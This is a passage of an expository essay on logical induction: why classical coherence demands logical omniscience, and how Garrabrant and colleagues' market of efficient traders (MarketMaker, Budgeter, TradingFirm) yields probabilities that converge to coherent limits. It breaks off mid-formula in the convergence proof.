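# Logical induction and the limiting probabilities of a bounded reasoner

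## Uncertainty about logical facts and what classical probability says about it

A logical inductor is a computer program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities each day as new proofs arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016), working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They defined it by a betting test in which the program's probabilities serve as prices. The program passes if no efficient betting strategy that risks a limited sum can win an unlimited one, and they proved that a program can pass. The probability of each sentence then converges to a fixed number, its limiting probability. Together, the limiting probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability, which the probabilities on a single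 day generally do not.

Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. This older problem leads to the question of what a bounded reasoner's limiting probabilities are like, and how useful they are to a reasoner who never reaches them.

### Coins and digits

Suppose a computer has one input wire and one output wire, and you know exactly which program it runs. You might still be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you have not done the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call the uncertainty about the coin empirical and the uncertainty about the digit logical. Thinking for longer can reduce your uncertainty about the digit without any new observation, but you have to look at the coin to learn how it fell.

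People regularly assign probabilities to logical claims they are unsure of, and these probabilities are often sensible. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about that digit is random. Yuan also mentions large numbers that might be prime. Before anyone has tried dividing a large number N by anything, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number. Each such number is either prime or not, and a long enough calculation would determine which.

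Mathematicians also change their opinions of conjectures without proofs. In a comment under Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere among finite three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture and gathered evidence for that one. Although the evidence did not bear directly on the Poincaré conjecture, most experts came to believe both conjectures years before Grigori Perelman proved them.

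In Corfield's example, you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that when the height is zero, your formula gives the area of the flat ring between two circles, as any correct formula must. Suppose there was a 10% chance that your formula was wrong and would pass this check anyway. Bayes' theorem then raises your confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, even though you learned only a bit of algebra that you could have done yourself.

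This looks like ordinary, competent use of probability. To see why the classical theory forbids it, one needs a little logic.

### Sentences, theories and completions

A sentence is a statement in a formal language with no free variables. For example, "1+1=2" is a sentence, but "x+1=2" is not one until x is given a value. A theory is a consistent set of axioms that a program can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern counting, addition and multiplication on the whole numbers and allow proof by induction. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof.

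PA has a short proof of "1+1=2". S(x) denotes the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of the axioms are x+0 = x and x+S(y) = S(x+y). By the second axiom, S(0)+S(0) = S(S(0)+0), which equals S(S(0)) by the first.

A sentence is decidable if the theory proves it or refutes it (proves its negation). "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is decidable in PA because finding the digit takes a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation line by line. A sentence is still decidable if its shortest proof would fill more paper than the Earth could hold.

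A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Kurt Gödel found the classic example in 1931. It uses a code that turns proofs into numbers to express that PA is consistent, meaning that no proof from PA's axioms ends in "0=1". PA cannot prove this sentence, given that PA is consistent, and cannot refute it, given that PA proves no falsehoods about whole numbers.

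A completion of a theory is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence, with all the theory's theorems assigned true. For example, suppose a language has just two basic statements, A and B, and a theory has the single axiom "A or B". This theory has three completions: both statements true, only A true, and only B true. The sentence "A or B" is decidable and true in all three, whereas A is independent and true in two. PA has infinitely many completions. "PA is consistent" is true in some and false in others, but each digit of π is the same in all of them.

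### The coherence conditions

Now let P assign to every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent, relative to a theory, if it meets these conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever the theory proves φ, and P(φ) = 0 whenever the theory refutes φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The rule for "or" is finite additivity. Yuan lists a slightly different set of conditions that comes to the same thing.

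Under these conditions, a coherent reasoner is at least as sure of a sentence's consequences as of the sentence itself, and this causes most of the problems discussed later. Suppose the theory proves "if φ then ψ". The sentences "φ" and "ψ but not φ" exclude each other, and together they cover exactly the cases in which ψ holds. So P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ but not φ). (This uses the fact that provably equivalent sentences have equal probability, which is true because the probability of each must add up to 1 with the probability of the other's negation.) Since no probability is negative, P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

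Coherence can also be pictured in terms of weights on completions. In the toy theory, suppose the completion where A and B are both true has weight 0.5, the one where only A is true has weight 0.3, and the one where only B is true has weight 0.2. If the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true, then P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.7 and P(A or B) = 1, and all the conditions hold. Yuan states the general theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that the coherent assignments are exactly those that come from a probability distribution over the theory's models. A model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold, and each model fixes a completion, since every sentence is either true or false in it. A coherent reasoner is therefore unsure only about which completion is the right one. This is a reasonable description of doubt about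 whether PA is consistent, but it already looks odd as a description of doubt about π.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that degrees of belief should be coherent goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *The subjective theory* reports that Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death at 26, and that de Finetti had a full exposition by 1928 and published first, in 1930.

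They treat a degree of belief as a price. If your probability for a sentence is 0.3, you regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and you will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such trades, each fair by your prices, that together lose you money whatever the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with two bets. You assign a probability of 0.51 to both a sentence S and "not S". A bookie sells you a ticket on each that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and you pay $1.02 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so you lose two cents whether or not S is true. If your two prices were 48 cents each, the bookie would instead buy both tickets from you for 96 cents and collect $1. You avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

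For every other breach of coherence, the bookie also has a set of bets that guarantees you a loss. If you price a theorem at 90 cents, the bookie buys the ticket and collects $1, so you lose ten cents. If you price two exclusive sentences at 30 cents each and their disjunction at 50, the bookie sells you the two separate tickets for 60 cents and buys the ticket on the disjunction for 50. The payouts cancel in every case, so you again lose ten cents. R. S. Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets against coherent prices guarantees a loss.

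Philosophers have disputed this argument for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that you can always decline to bet. Also, a pair of tickets that guarantees a loss to one side guarantees a gain to the other. Alan Hájek used that symmetry to construct a mirror-image argument for incoherence, then showed that it fails if the reasoner accepts every bet that looks fair or better than fair to her. The money probably matters less than it seems to. Someone who would pay $1.02 for the two tickets on S values a certain dollar at $1.02, which is confused even if no bookie ever comes along. The argument seems hard to resist for sentences like S, where anybody can see that exactly one ticket will pay.

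### Why coherence requires knowledge of every theorem

The problem arises when nobody yet knows which tickets will pay. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Call this sentence φ, and suppose it is true. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. The digit comes out of a finite calculation, so PA proves φ.
2. If PA proves φ, it also proves "if 1+1=2 then φ", since a conditional with a true second half is true whatever its first half.
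3. A coherent reasoner is at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it, so P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ).
4. "1+1=2" is a theorem and has probability 1. Therefore P(φ) = 1.

If the digit is something else, the same steps applied to "not φ" give P(φ) = 0. So a coherent reasoner must be as certain about the digit as about 1+1=2, even before doing any calculation. The same argument applies to every decidable sentence, however long its proof, and philosophers call the resulting requirement logical omniscience.

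Human mathematicians fall far short of this standard, as the Poincaré conjecture shows. Henri Poincaré posed it in 1904, and Perelman proved it in papers of 2002 and 2003. A coherent reasoner who started from the axioms used in the proof would have given the conjecture probability 1 in 1904. By that standard, every expert who was undecided before Thurston's work, or more confident but still not certain after it, was making a mistake. The person with the cone formula was also making a mistake, because their confidence should have been 0 or 1 from the start.

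Someone who gives each possible digit probability 1/10 makes only one mistake, which is to give the one sentence that is a theorem a probability below 1. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so no bookie can guarantee a profit just by combining bets on different digits. But a bookie who has calculated the right digit can buy its ticket for ten cents and collect $1. This is a Dutch book by de Finetti's definition because the payout does not depend on any contingent fact, although the bookie's only advantage is having computed something that the reasoner has not. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that knowing one logical fact that the other side does not is enough to run a Dutch book of this kind.

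One could reply that a loss should count as "sure" only if someone could foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this reading, on which a reasoner may give a necessary falsehood some positive probability as long as nobody yet knows that it is false. This allows the probability of 1/10, but it makes coherence depend on what people happen to know, and it doesn't settle whether the reasoner or the bookie must be able to foresee the loss. A mechanical test for logical truth wouldn't help either, because no such test works for every sentence.

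Another option is to require certainty only about tautologies, the sentences that are true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" work. Some formulations of the probability axioms require only this. A reasoner can test for a tautology mechanically by trying every combination of true and false for the basic statements. But a sentence built from 300 basic statements has about 10^90 combinations, so a reasoner who checks them one by one will not finish that either.

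As a standard for someone who hasn't done the calculation, coherence can also favour people who seem to be reasoning worse. A reasoner who guesses a digit at random and declares herself certain of it has a one in ten chance of being coherent about that digit, while a reasoner who spreads her belief evenly over all ten digits has no chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that when people must post odds on a sentence they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, an extreme price might be right, but any price in between exposes them to a sure loss, even though an in-between price may be the one that fits the evidence.

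In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good considered the sentence "the millionth digit of π is a 7". He said that a probability of about 1/10 was the natural one for betting, but conceded that his own theory ruled it out. He suggested requiring equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities only once someone has seen that they are equivalent. In 1967, Leonard Savage responded to the same problem by asking for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and Ian Hacking proposed weaker versions of coherence and of the Dutch book test.

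Good also thought that the matter was important in practice. He noted that chess players and applied mathematicians regularly save time by assuming a result that merely seems very likely, as when someone assumes a sequence is near its limit because the last three terms are close together. Letting the reasoner ignore implications that nobody has proved yet permits such judgments, but doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones. Before the calculation, the reasoner could give the digit a probability of either 1/10 or 9/10.

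### A reasoner with finite time

Here, a bounded reasoner need not be fast, but it has a finite amount of computing time each day, which may grow from day to day. By any given day it has read only finitely many proofs, with infinitely many theorems still to come. Its probabilities therefore form a sequence, with one assignment for each day, whereas classical probability has a single assignment that only new observations can change.

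Software that has to act before a proof is finished faces uncertainty about logical facts. *Math for AI safety*, a survey from September 2026, considers programs that play games against each other and can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The survey points out that FairBot and its time-limited variants distinguish only two cases, proved within the budget or not proved. It suggests logical induction as a way for such an agent to have intermediate confidence while it searches for a proof.

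For the digit of π, a bounded reasoner can start at 1/10, and once it finishes the calculation it should move to 1 or 0 and stay there, as coherence requires. "PA is consistent" is a harder case, because a reasoner who works from PA's axioms will never find a proof or a refutation. The sentence's probability might never settle. If it does, the limit has to fit with the probabilities of infinitely many other sentences, many of which also can't be proved or refuted from those axioms.

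A good final value also doesn't guarantee good judgment along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that is 100% sure that a certain program will output 0 and also 100% sure that it will output 1, until the day it can run the program and corrects itself. Its beliefs about that program are correct in the limit. We therefore need to ask whether a bounded reasoner's probabilities can approach coherent ones for all sentences at once and, if they can, what those limits would be like and how much they would help someone who has to act on a particular day.

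## How a logical inductor is defined and built

In the classical Dutch book argument, the bookie may use any logical fact, however long it takes to work out. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookies whose strategies a fast program could write, so their reasoner is allowed to lose to a bookie who has done a very long calculation. It may also lose a finite amount to any bookie. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes this as a weaker form of the test that Ramsey and de Finetti used.

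### The deductive process and the market

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite list of theorems, D_n, on each day n and never drops a theorem from the list. In the 2016 paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database. For a process to count as a deductive process for a particular theory, its lists must together rule out exactly the assignments of truth values that the theory rules out.

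A market is a computable sequence P_1, P_2, P_3, ..., where each P_n assigns every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. P_n(φ) is both the reasoner's probability for φ on day n and the price in dollars at which the reasoner will buy or sell any number of shares of φ that day. Each share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so the day's probabilities fit in a finite table. They picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, where the reasoner fills in one new column each day. The spreadsheet contains only what the reasoner has written down so far, which separates its present beliefs from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people can see at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but have to count the ones if the sum is long.

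### Plausible worlds

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true.

Being a plausible world is a much weaker requirement than being a completion of the theory. Until the deductive process lists "1+1=2", some plausible worlds make that sentence false. A plausible world can also make "every number is even or odd" true and "7 is even or odd" false, because the second follows from the first only through the meaning of "every", and plausible worlds only have to be consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Such a world is no longer plausible once the process lists the second sentence, or the conditional from the first to the second.

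The weak requirement has the advantage that a program can check it for any finite set of sentences by trying combinations of true and false, as in the test for tautologies. No program can do the same for the completions of PA, because it would have to determine which sentences PA refutes.

The method does not use the meanings of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could number the basic statements and give the reasoner only messages such as "92305 or 19666 is true".

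### Traders

A trading strategy for day n is a finite list of sentences with a formula for each one. The formula gives the number of shares to buy, based on the prices up to and including day n. A negative number means a sale, and fractions of a share are allowed. The formula may contain prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), whose denominator is never zero.

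For example, a strategy could buy max(0, a − b) shares, where a is φ's price on day 6 and b is ψ's price on day 7. If the prices are $0.50 and $0.20, it buys 0.3 shares. All the permitted operations are continuous, so a very small change in prices changes the order only very slightly.

The strategy also keeps track of cash. Suppose it buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a net cost of 60 cents. It is then $2.40 ahead in a world where only φ is true and $2.60 behind in one where only ψ is true. At the market's own prices, every trade is worth exactly zero, just as each bet in a Dutch book looks fair to the person who accepts it.

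A trader is a sequence of these strategies, one for each day. It is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as 5n³. The program can therefore use more steps each day, but the number of steps cannot grow exponentially.

A trader can make a profit without judging which sentences are true. For example, one trader in the paper buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" has the lower price and sells the other, in proportion to the difference in price. It profits from any lasting gap between the prices, whatever φ is about.

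### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus $1 for every share it holds of a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world that is plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

In the paper's example, a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10. By the end of day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, so it is $4.50 behind in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10, those worlds are no longer plausible. The trader's ten shares cost $5 and are worth $10 in every remaining world, so it is $5 ahead. By day 100, it is $50 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below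 −$4.50 and grows without limit.

A trader can also exploit a market without buying any sentence that the theory proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither proves nor refutes φ or ψ individually. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares together are worth at least $10. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither set of shares will ever pay out, because the process will never list φ or ψ individually. If the trader can repeat the purchase forever at those prices, it exploits the market.

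This counts as profit even though nobody ever collects any money. One share of each sentence makes a package worth at least a dollar however the theory is completed, and this reasoner sells the package for 50 cents, which is the same kind of confusion as paying $1.02 for a certain dollar. If only actual payouts counted, the reasoner could put any prices on independent sentences, even prices that were inconsistent with each other.

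A Dutch book also differs from exploitation in that it wins whatever the outcome, while an exploiting trader needs only the possibility of unlimited gain. The trader may stay behind forever in some plausible worlds, as long as its losses there are bounded. In this respect, avoiding exploitation is harder for the reasoner than avoiding a Dutch book. But a trader that wins a million dollars and then stops has not exploited the reasoner, because its gains are bounded.

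A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Since a program can list the theorems of any theory, every theory has one.

### Why traders must react continuously

The proof constructs each day's prices to account for how traders will respond to those same prices, so it relies on the rule that traders' formulas are continuous.

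Consider a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". PA can express it because the market is a program and PA can describe what programs output. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price. It gains 51 cents if the price is 49 cents and 50 cents if the price is 50 cents, and it gains at least 50 cents at every other price. With a new sentence of this kind each day, such a trader could exploit every market, so no market would satisfy the criterion.

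A continuous trader has to pass through zero on its way from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change steadily in between, so that it trades nothing at exactly 50 cents. In effect, a continuous trader can read prices only to a limited precision. (The probabilities that a logical inductor gives to these sentences, taking a new one each day, approach 50%.)

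Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, dealt with the same difficulty in ordinary forecasting. They discuss an example by the statistician Philip Dawid in which an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low and every other forecast is too high, whatever method the forecaster uses. They responded by testing forecasts only with continuous betting strategies. In Dawid's example, their method's forecasts approach 0.5, and nobody who reads the forecasts to a finite precision can detect the error.

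### MarketMaker

The algorithm has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trading strategy and finds prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing. *Defensive Forecasting* already covers the simplest case, a single yes-or-no event. A gambler announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares the gambler will buy at price p, and the forecaster then chooses p.

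- If S is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price and no bet takes place.
- If S is positive at every price, the forecaster chooses 1, and the gambler pays $1 for shares that can never be worth more than $1.
- If S is negative at every price, the forecaster chooses 0, and the gambler gives shares away.

A continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign, so there are no other cases. In all of them, the gambler gains nothing whether or not the event happens. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to a lemma by the computer scientist Leonid Levin and credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version for betting games, in 2004.

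Suppose that one trader buys 2(0.8 − p) shares of φ at price p and another buys 0.5 − p. Together they buy 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The first trader would stop trading at a price of 0.8 and the second at 0.5. The market price is the average of these two prices, with double weight on 0.8 because the first trader reacts twice as strongly to changes in price.

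If a third trader always buys one share, the total becomes 3.1 − 3p. This is positive at every price from 0 to 1, so MarketMaker sets the price at $1. At that price, the first two traders together sell 0.9 shares and the third buys one. The three buy a net 0.1 shares at $1 each, which gains them nothing if φ is true and loses them ten cents if it is false. If the third trader's orders had half the weight, the total would be 2.6 − 3p and the price about 87 cents.

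Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed how a market price can average opinions and also learn. Each bettor stakes the share of their wealth that, by their own beliefs, makes it grow fastest in the long run. The market price is then the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs. For example, if two bettors are equally rich and have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, the price is 0.7. If the event happens, the first bettor then holds about 64% of the money, and if neither belief changes, the next round's price is about 0.76. This shift in wealth follows Bayes' theorem exactly. The paper also proves that the market's total prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, never exceeds that of the best bettor by more than ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. With a hundred equally rich bettors, the excess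 is at most about 4.6, however many rounds they play.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of this idea to every sentence of a formal language. The extension needs a more complex construction because the outcome of each of Beygelzimer's events is known before the next round of betting, but a logical sentence may go unproved for a very long time, or forever.

The construction also has to set many prices at once, because a strategy's order for φ may depend on the price of ψ. Changing a price to stop the trade in φ can therefore start a new trade in ψ. The proof that MarketMaker works uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to deal with this. If a strategy trades m sentences, their prices are a point in an m-dimensional cube, and by Brouwer's theorem any continuous map from such a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself.

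The map in the proof adds to each price the number of shares that the strategy would buy at the current prices, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. If the map leaves a price unchanged, the strategy either doesn't trade that sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. None of these can make a gain in any world. At a fixed point, the map leaves every price unchanged, so the strategy as a whole cannot gain either.

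Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but gives no method for finding them, and they might not be rational numbers. MarketMaker therefore searches for an approximation. On day n, it goes through the finite tables of rational prices one by one and stops at the first table at which the strategy gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Checking a table takes finitely many steps, since m sentences have at most 2^m combinations of true and false. The search must succeed eventually because the strategy is continuous, so every table close enough to the fixed point passes.

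In the two-trader example, suppose the traders repeat their strategies daily and the search tries fractions in order of their denominators. On day 1 the limit on the strategy's gain is 50 cents. The search stops at a price of 1/2, where the traders together buy 0.6 shares and gain 30 cents if φ is true. On day 2 the limit is 25 cents, so the search rejects 1/2 and stops at 2/3, which also passes on days 3 and 4. It stops at 5/7 on day 5, and at exactly 7/10 on day 6 and every later day.

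The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on always add up to less than 1, so MarketMaker can keep any one trader's total winnings below $1 forever. This limit holds in every world, and MarketMaker never uses the deductive process to enforce it, so the limit doesn't explain how theorems affect the prices.

### Budgeter

MarketMaker stops one trader from exploiting the market, but a logical inductor must stop infinitely many. Adding all the traders' orders together and giving MarketMaker the total is not enough, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains in the total, and the second trader would still exploit the market.

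Budgeter removes this problem by changing a trader's orders so that its net worth never falls below −b dollars in any plausible world, where b is the trader's budget. In each plausible world, the trader has b dollars plus whatever it has gained or lost so far. If the day's order could lose more than that in some plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until it no longer can. For example, a new trader with a budget of $1 whose order could lose $4 may place only a quarter of it. If the trader's original orders have taken its net worth to −b or lower in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later orders.

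A trader's past gains add to the amount it may stake, so successful traders can place larger orders over time. The construction scales down orders that could exceed this limit. The scaling factor is a continuous function of the prices, so the scaled orders still form a valid trading strategy.

A budget that is too small can stop a good trader from trading. Suppose a trader buys one share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem is due to be proved on day 10. With a budget of $4, the trader has lost its whole budget in some plausible worlds after eight days, so Budgeter cancels all its orders from day 9 on. It keeps its eight shares but can never buy another. With a budget of $5, Budgeter never interferes, because the trader's worst loss is $4.50. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so any budget above that bound leaves its orders unchanged and it still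 exploits the market.

Theorems affect prices through the traders' budgets, as the three-trader example shows. Suppose the trader who always buys one share of φ has a budget of $3, ignoring the small tolerance in the search. It pays $1 a day, and as long as φ has no proof, it loses that dollar in the plausible worlds where φ is false. After three days its budget is gone, and the price falls from $1 back to 70 cents. But if the deductive process lists φ on day 2, every share is worth the dollar the trader paid for it in every plausible world from then on, so the budget never runs out and the price stays at $1.

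If the process instead refutes φ, the buyer still runs out of money. The price again falls to 70 cents, where the first trader loses 14 cents a day on its 0.2 shares until its budget runs out too. That leaves only the trader who buys 0.5 − p shares. The price settles at 50 cents, where this trader doesn't trade and so never loses money, and it would stay there forever even though φ has been refuted. Correcting the price requires another trader, such as one who sells a share of φ every day after the refutation. This seller never loses money, and its orders push the price to zero. Prices respond only to patterns that some trader acts on, so the algorithm needs to include every efficient trader.

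### TradingFirm

TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one strategy, so it first needs a list of them. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm instead lists pairs, each consisting of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid trading strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it as that trader's strategy for the day. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every pair gives an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears in the list.

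The k-th trader starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day. TradingFirm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, because the budget a trader needs is not known in advance. It multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by a weight of 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results. For example, the first trader with a budget of $1 has weight 1/4, and the third trader with a budget of $2 has weight 1/32. The weights add up to 1.

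Each trader has infinitely many copies, but the sum is still computable. On any day, TradingFirm can calculate a limit on how much each active trader could have lost by then. Budgets above that limit make no difference, so the copies with those budgets all place the same order, and TradingFirm can treat them as one copy with their combined weight.

This arrangement draws heavily on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. No program can carry out this method in full. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. A hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory has to predict the data itself, while a trader can contribute something as small as the fact that φ and "not not φ" should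 have the same price. A trader can also respond to the combined prices and bet against their errors.

### Why no efficient trader wins without limit

Each day, the full algorithm gives TradingFirm the earlier prices and gets back a combined strategy for that day. It then gives this strategy to MarketMaker, which returns the new prices. This is not circular because the strategy is a set of formulas that take the day's prices as inputs, and MarketMaker uses those formulas to find the prices.

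To see that the result is a logical inductor, suppose that some efficient trader exploited these prices.

1. The trader appears in TradingFirm's list, say at number k. The list leaves out its trades before day k, but these are finitely many and change its net worth by a limited amount. So the listed version also exploits the prices.
2. The listed version's losses have a limit. For some whole-dollar budget b above that limit, Budgeter leaves its orders alone, and this copy exploits the prices too.
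3. TradingFirm includes this copy with weight 2^(−k−b). Every other copy can lose at most its own budget, and these budgets, multiplied by their weights, add up to less than $2. TradingFirm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times that of the exploiting copy, minus $2. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so TradingFirm exploits the prices as well.
4. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1 in every world, so TradingFirm cannot exploit the prices.

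The last two steps contradict each other, so no such trader exists. This proves the existence theorem, since every part of the algorithm is computable.

The same two bounds limit how much a trader can win. If TradingFirm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, the copy with number k and budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, that is $98,304. The limit doubles with each step down the list, so no single limit covers all traders. If only a trader far down the list acts on a pattern, the proof therefore allows very large losses before the prices must reflect that pattern.

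### The cost of the computation

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Suppose TradingFirm trades 20 sentences on some day. For each table of prices, MarketMaker may have to check about a million combinations of true and false. If it allows only fractions with denominators up to 10, each sentence has 33 possible prices, and there are about 2 × 10^30 possible tables. When there is only one price to find, MarketMaker can use a faster method that doesn't work for several prices at once, which is to halve an interval repeatedly. *Defensive Forecasting* reports experiments that located the right price this way, with ten halvings per forecast.

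Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for the algorithm. It depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists programs and the order in which MarketMaker tries rational numbers, and they don't specify either. They expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor runs each day and how quickly its probabilities settle, but they don't work it out. Users also cannot direct the computation towards a particular question, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

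Some of the computation is unavoidable, since a logical inductor for a theory like PA has to use more computation than any one of the traders it resists. Suppose a polynomial-time program could calculate the market's prices. A trader could run that program each day to find the price of a new sentence, "my price today is below 50 cents", and then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share. The continuity rule permits this order because it doesn't react to the price. The trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. By waiting for each result before trading again, the trader would limit its risk and exploit the market. So no polynomial-time program can compute the prices of such a logical inductor.

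Polynomial time was chosen to some extent for convenience, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't crucial to the definition. The same construction works with a smaller class of traders, such as those whose programs run in linear time. The reasoner can then be faster, but it misses patterns that only slower traders could find.

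## Why the prices converge and why the limit is finitely additive

The logical induction criterion concerns only traders and their net worth. It does not explicitly require prices to converge or to obey the laws of probability, and on a single day they may break all of those laws. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every sentence converges and that the limits are coherent. Both proofs work by contradiction. If the prices did not converge, or if their limits were incoherent, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the failure, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

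### Buying low and selling high

By the convergence theorem, the prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), ... that any logical inductor assigns to any sentence φ approach a single number between 0 and 1, called the limiting probability P∞(φ).

Suppose the prices of some sentence φ did not converge. Since they lie between 0 and 1, they would have to keep swinging between two separate levels. Say the price falls below 0.4 on infinitely many days and rises above 0.6 on infinitely many others. A trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.4, sell it when the price next rises above 0.6, and repeat.

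This trader earns at least 20 cents per cycle, so after ten cycles it has at least $2 in cash. If it then buys another share, it pays less than 40 cents, so it is still at least $1.60 ahead even in worlds where φ is false and the share is worth nothing. Its net worth never falls below −40 cents and grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

All of this profit comes from changes in the price. The trader never finds out whether φ is true, and the argument doesn't use the deductive process. The theorem therefore also covers independent sentences. For example, the price of "PA is consistent" converges even though PA will never prove or refute it.

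Price swings in a different sentence, or between different levels, require a different trader. We don't need to identify that trader, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader.

### Continuous thresholds and tracked holdings

This trader breaks the continuity rule because it buys a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1 cents. The full proof fixes this by making the thresholds gradual. The repaired trader starts to buy when the price drops below 45 cents and buys its full amount at 40 cents or less. It starts to sell above 55 cents and sells everything at 60 cents or more.

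The other repair limits the trader's risk. If the price stays low for many days, a trader that buys every day can accumulate many shares. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares over several days and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. If it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it makes money on every batch. But once it holds the 1,000 shares, it is about $380 behind in the worlds where φ is false, and the next batch puts it about $3,800 behind. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

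The repaired trader avoids this by keeping track of its holding, H, which starts at zero. Its order for the day is

(1 − H) × B − H × S,

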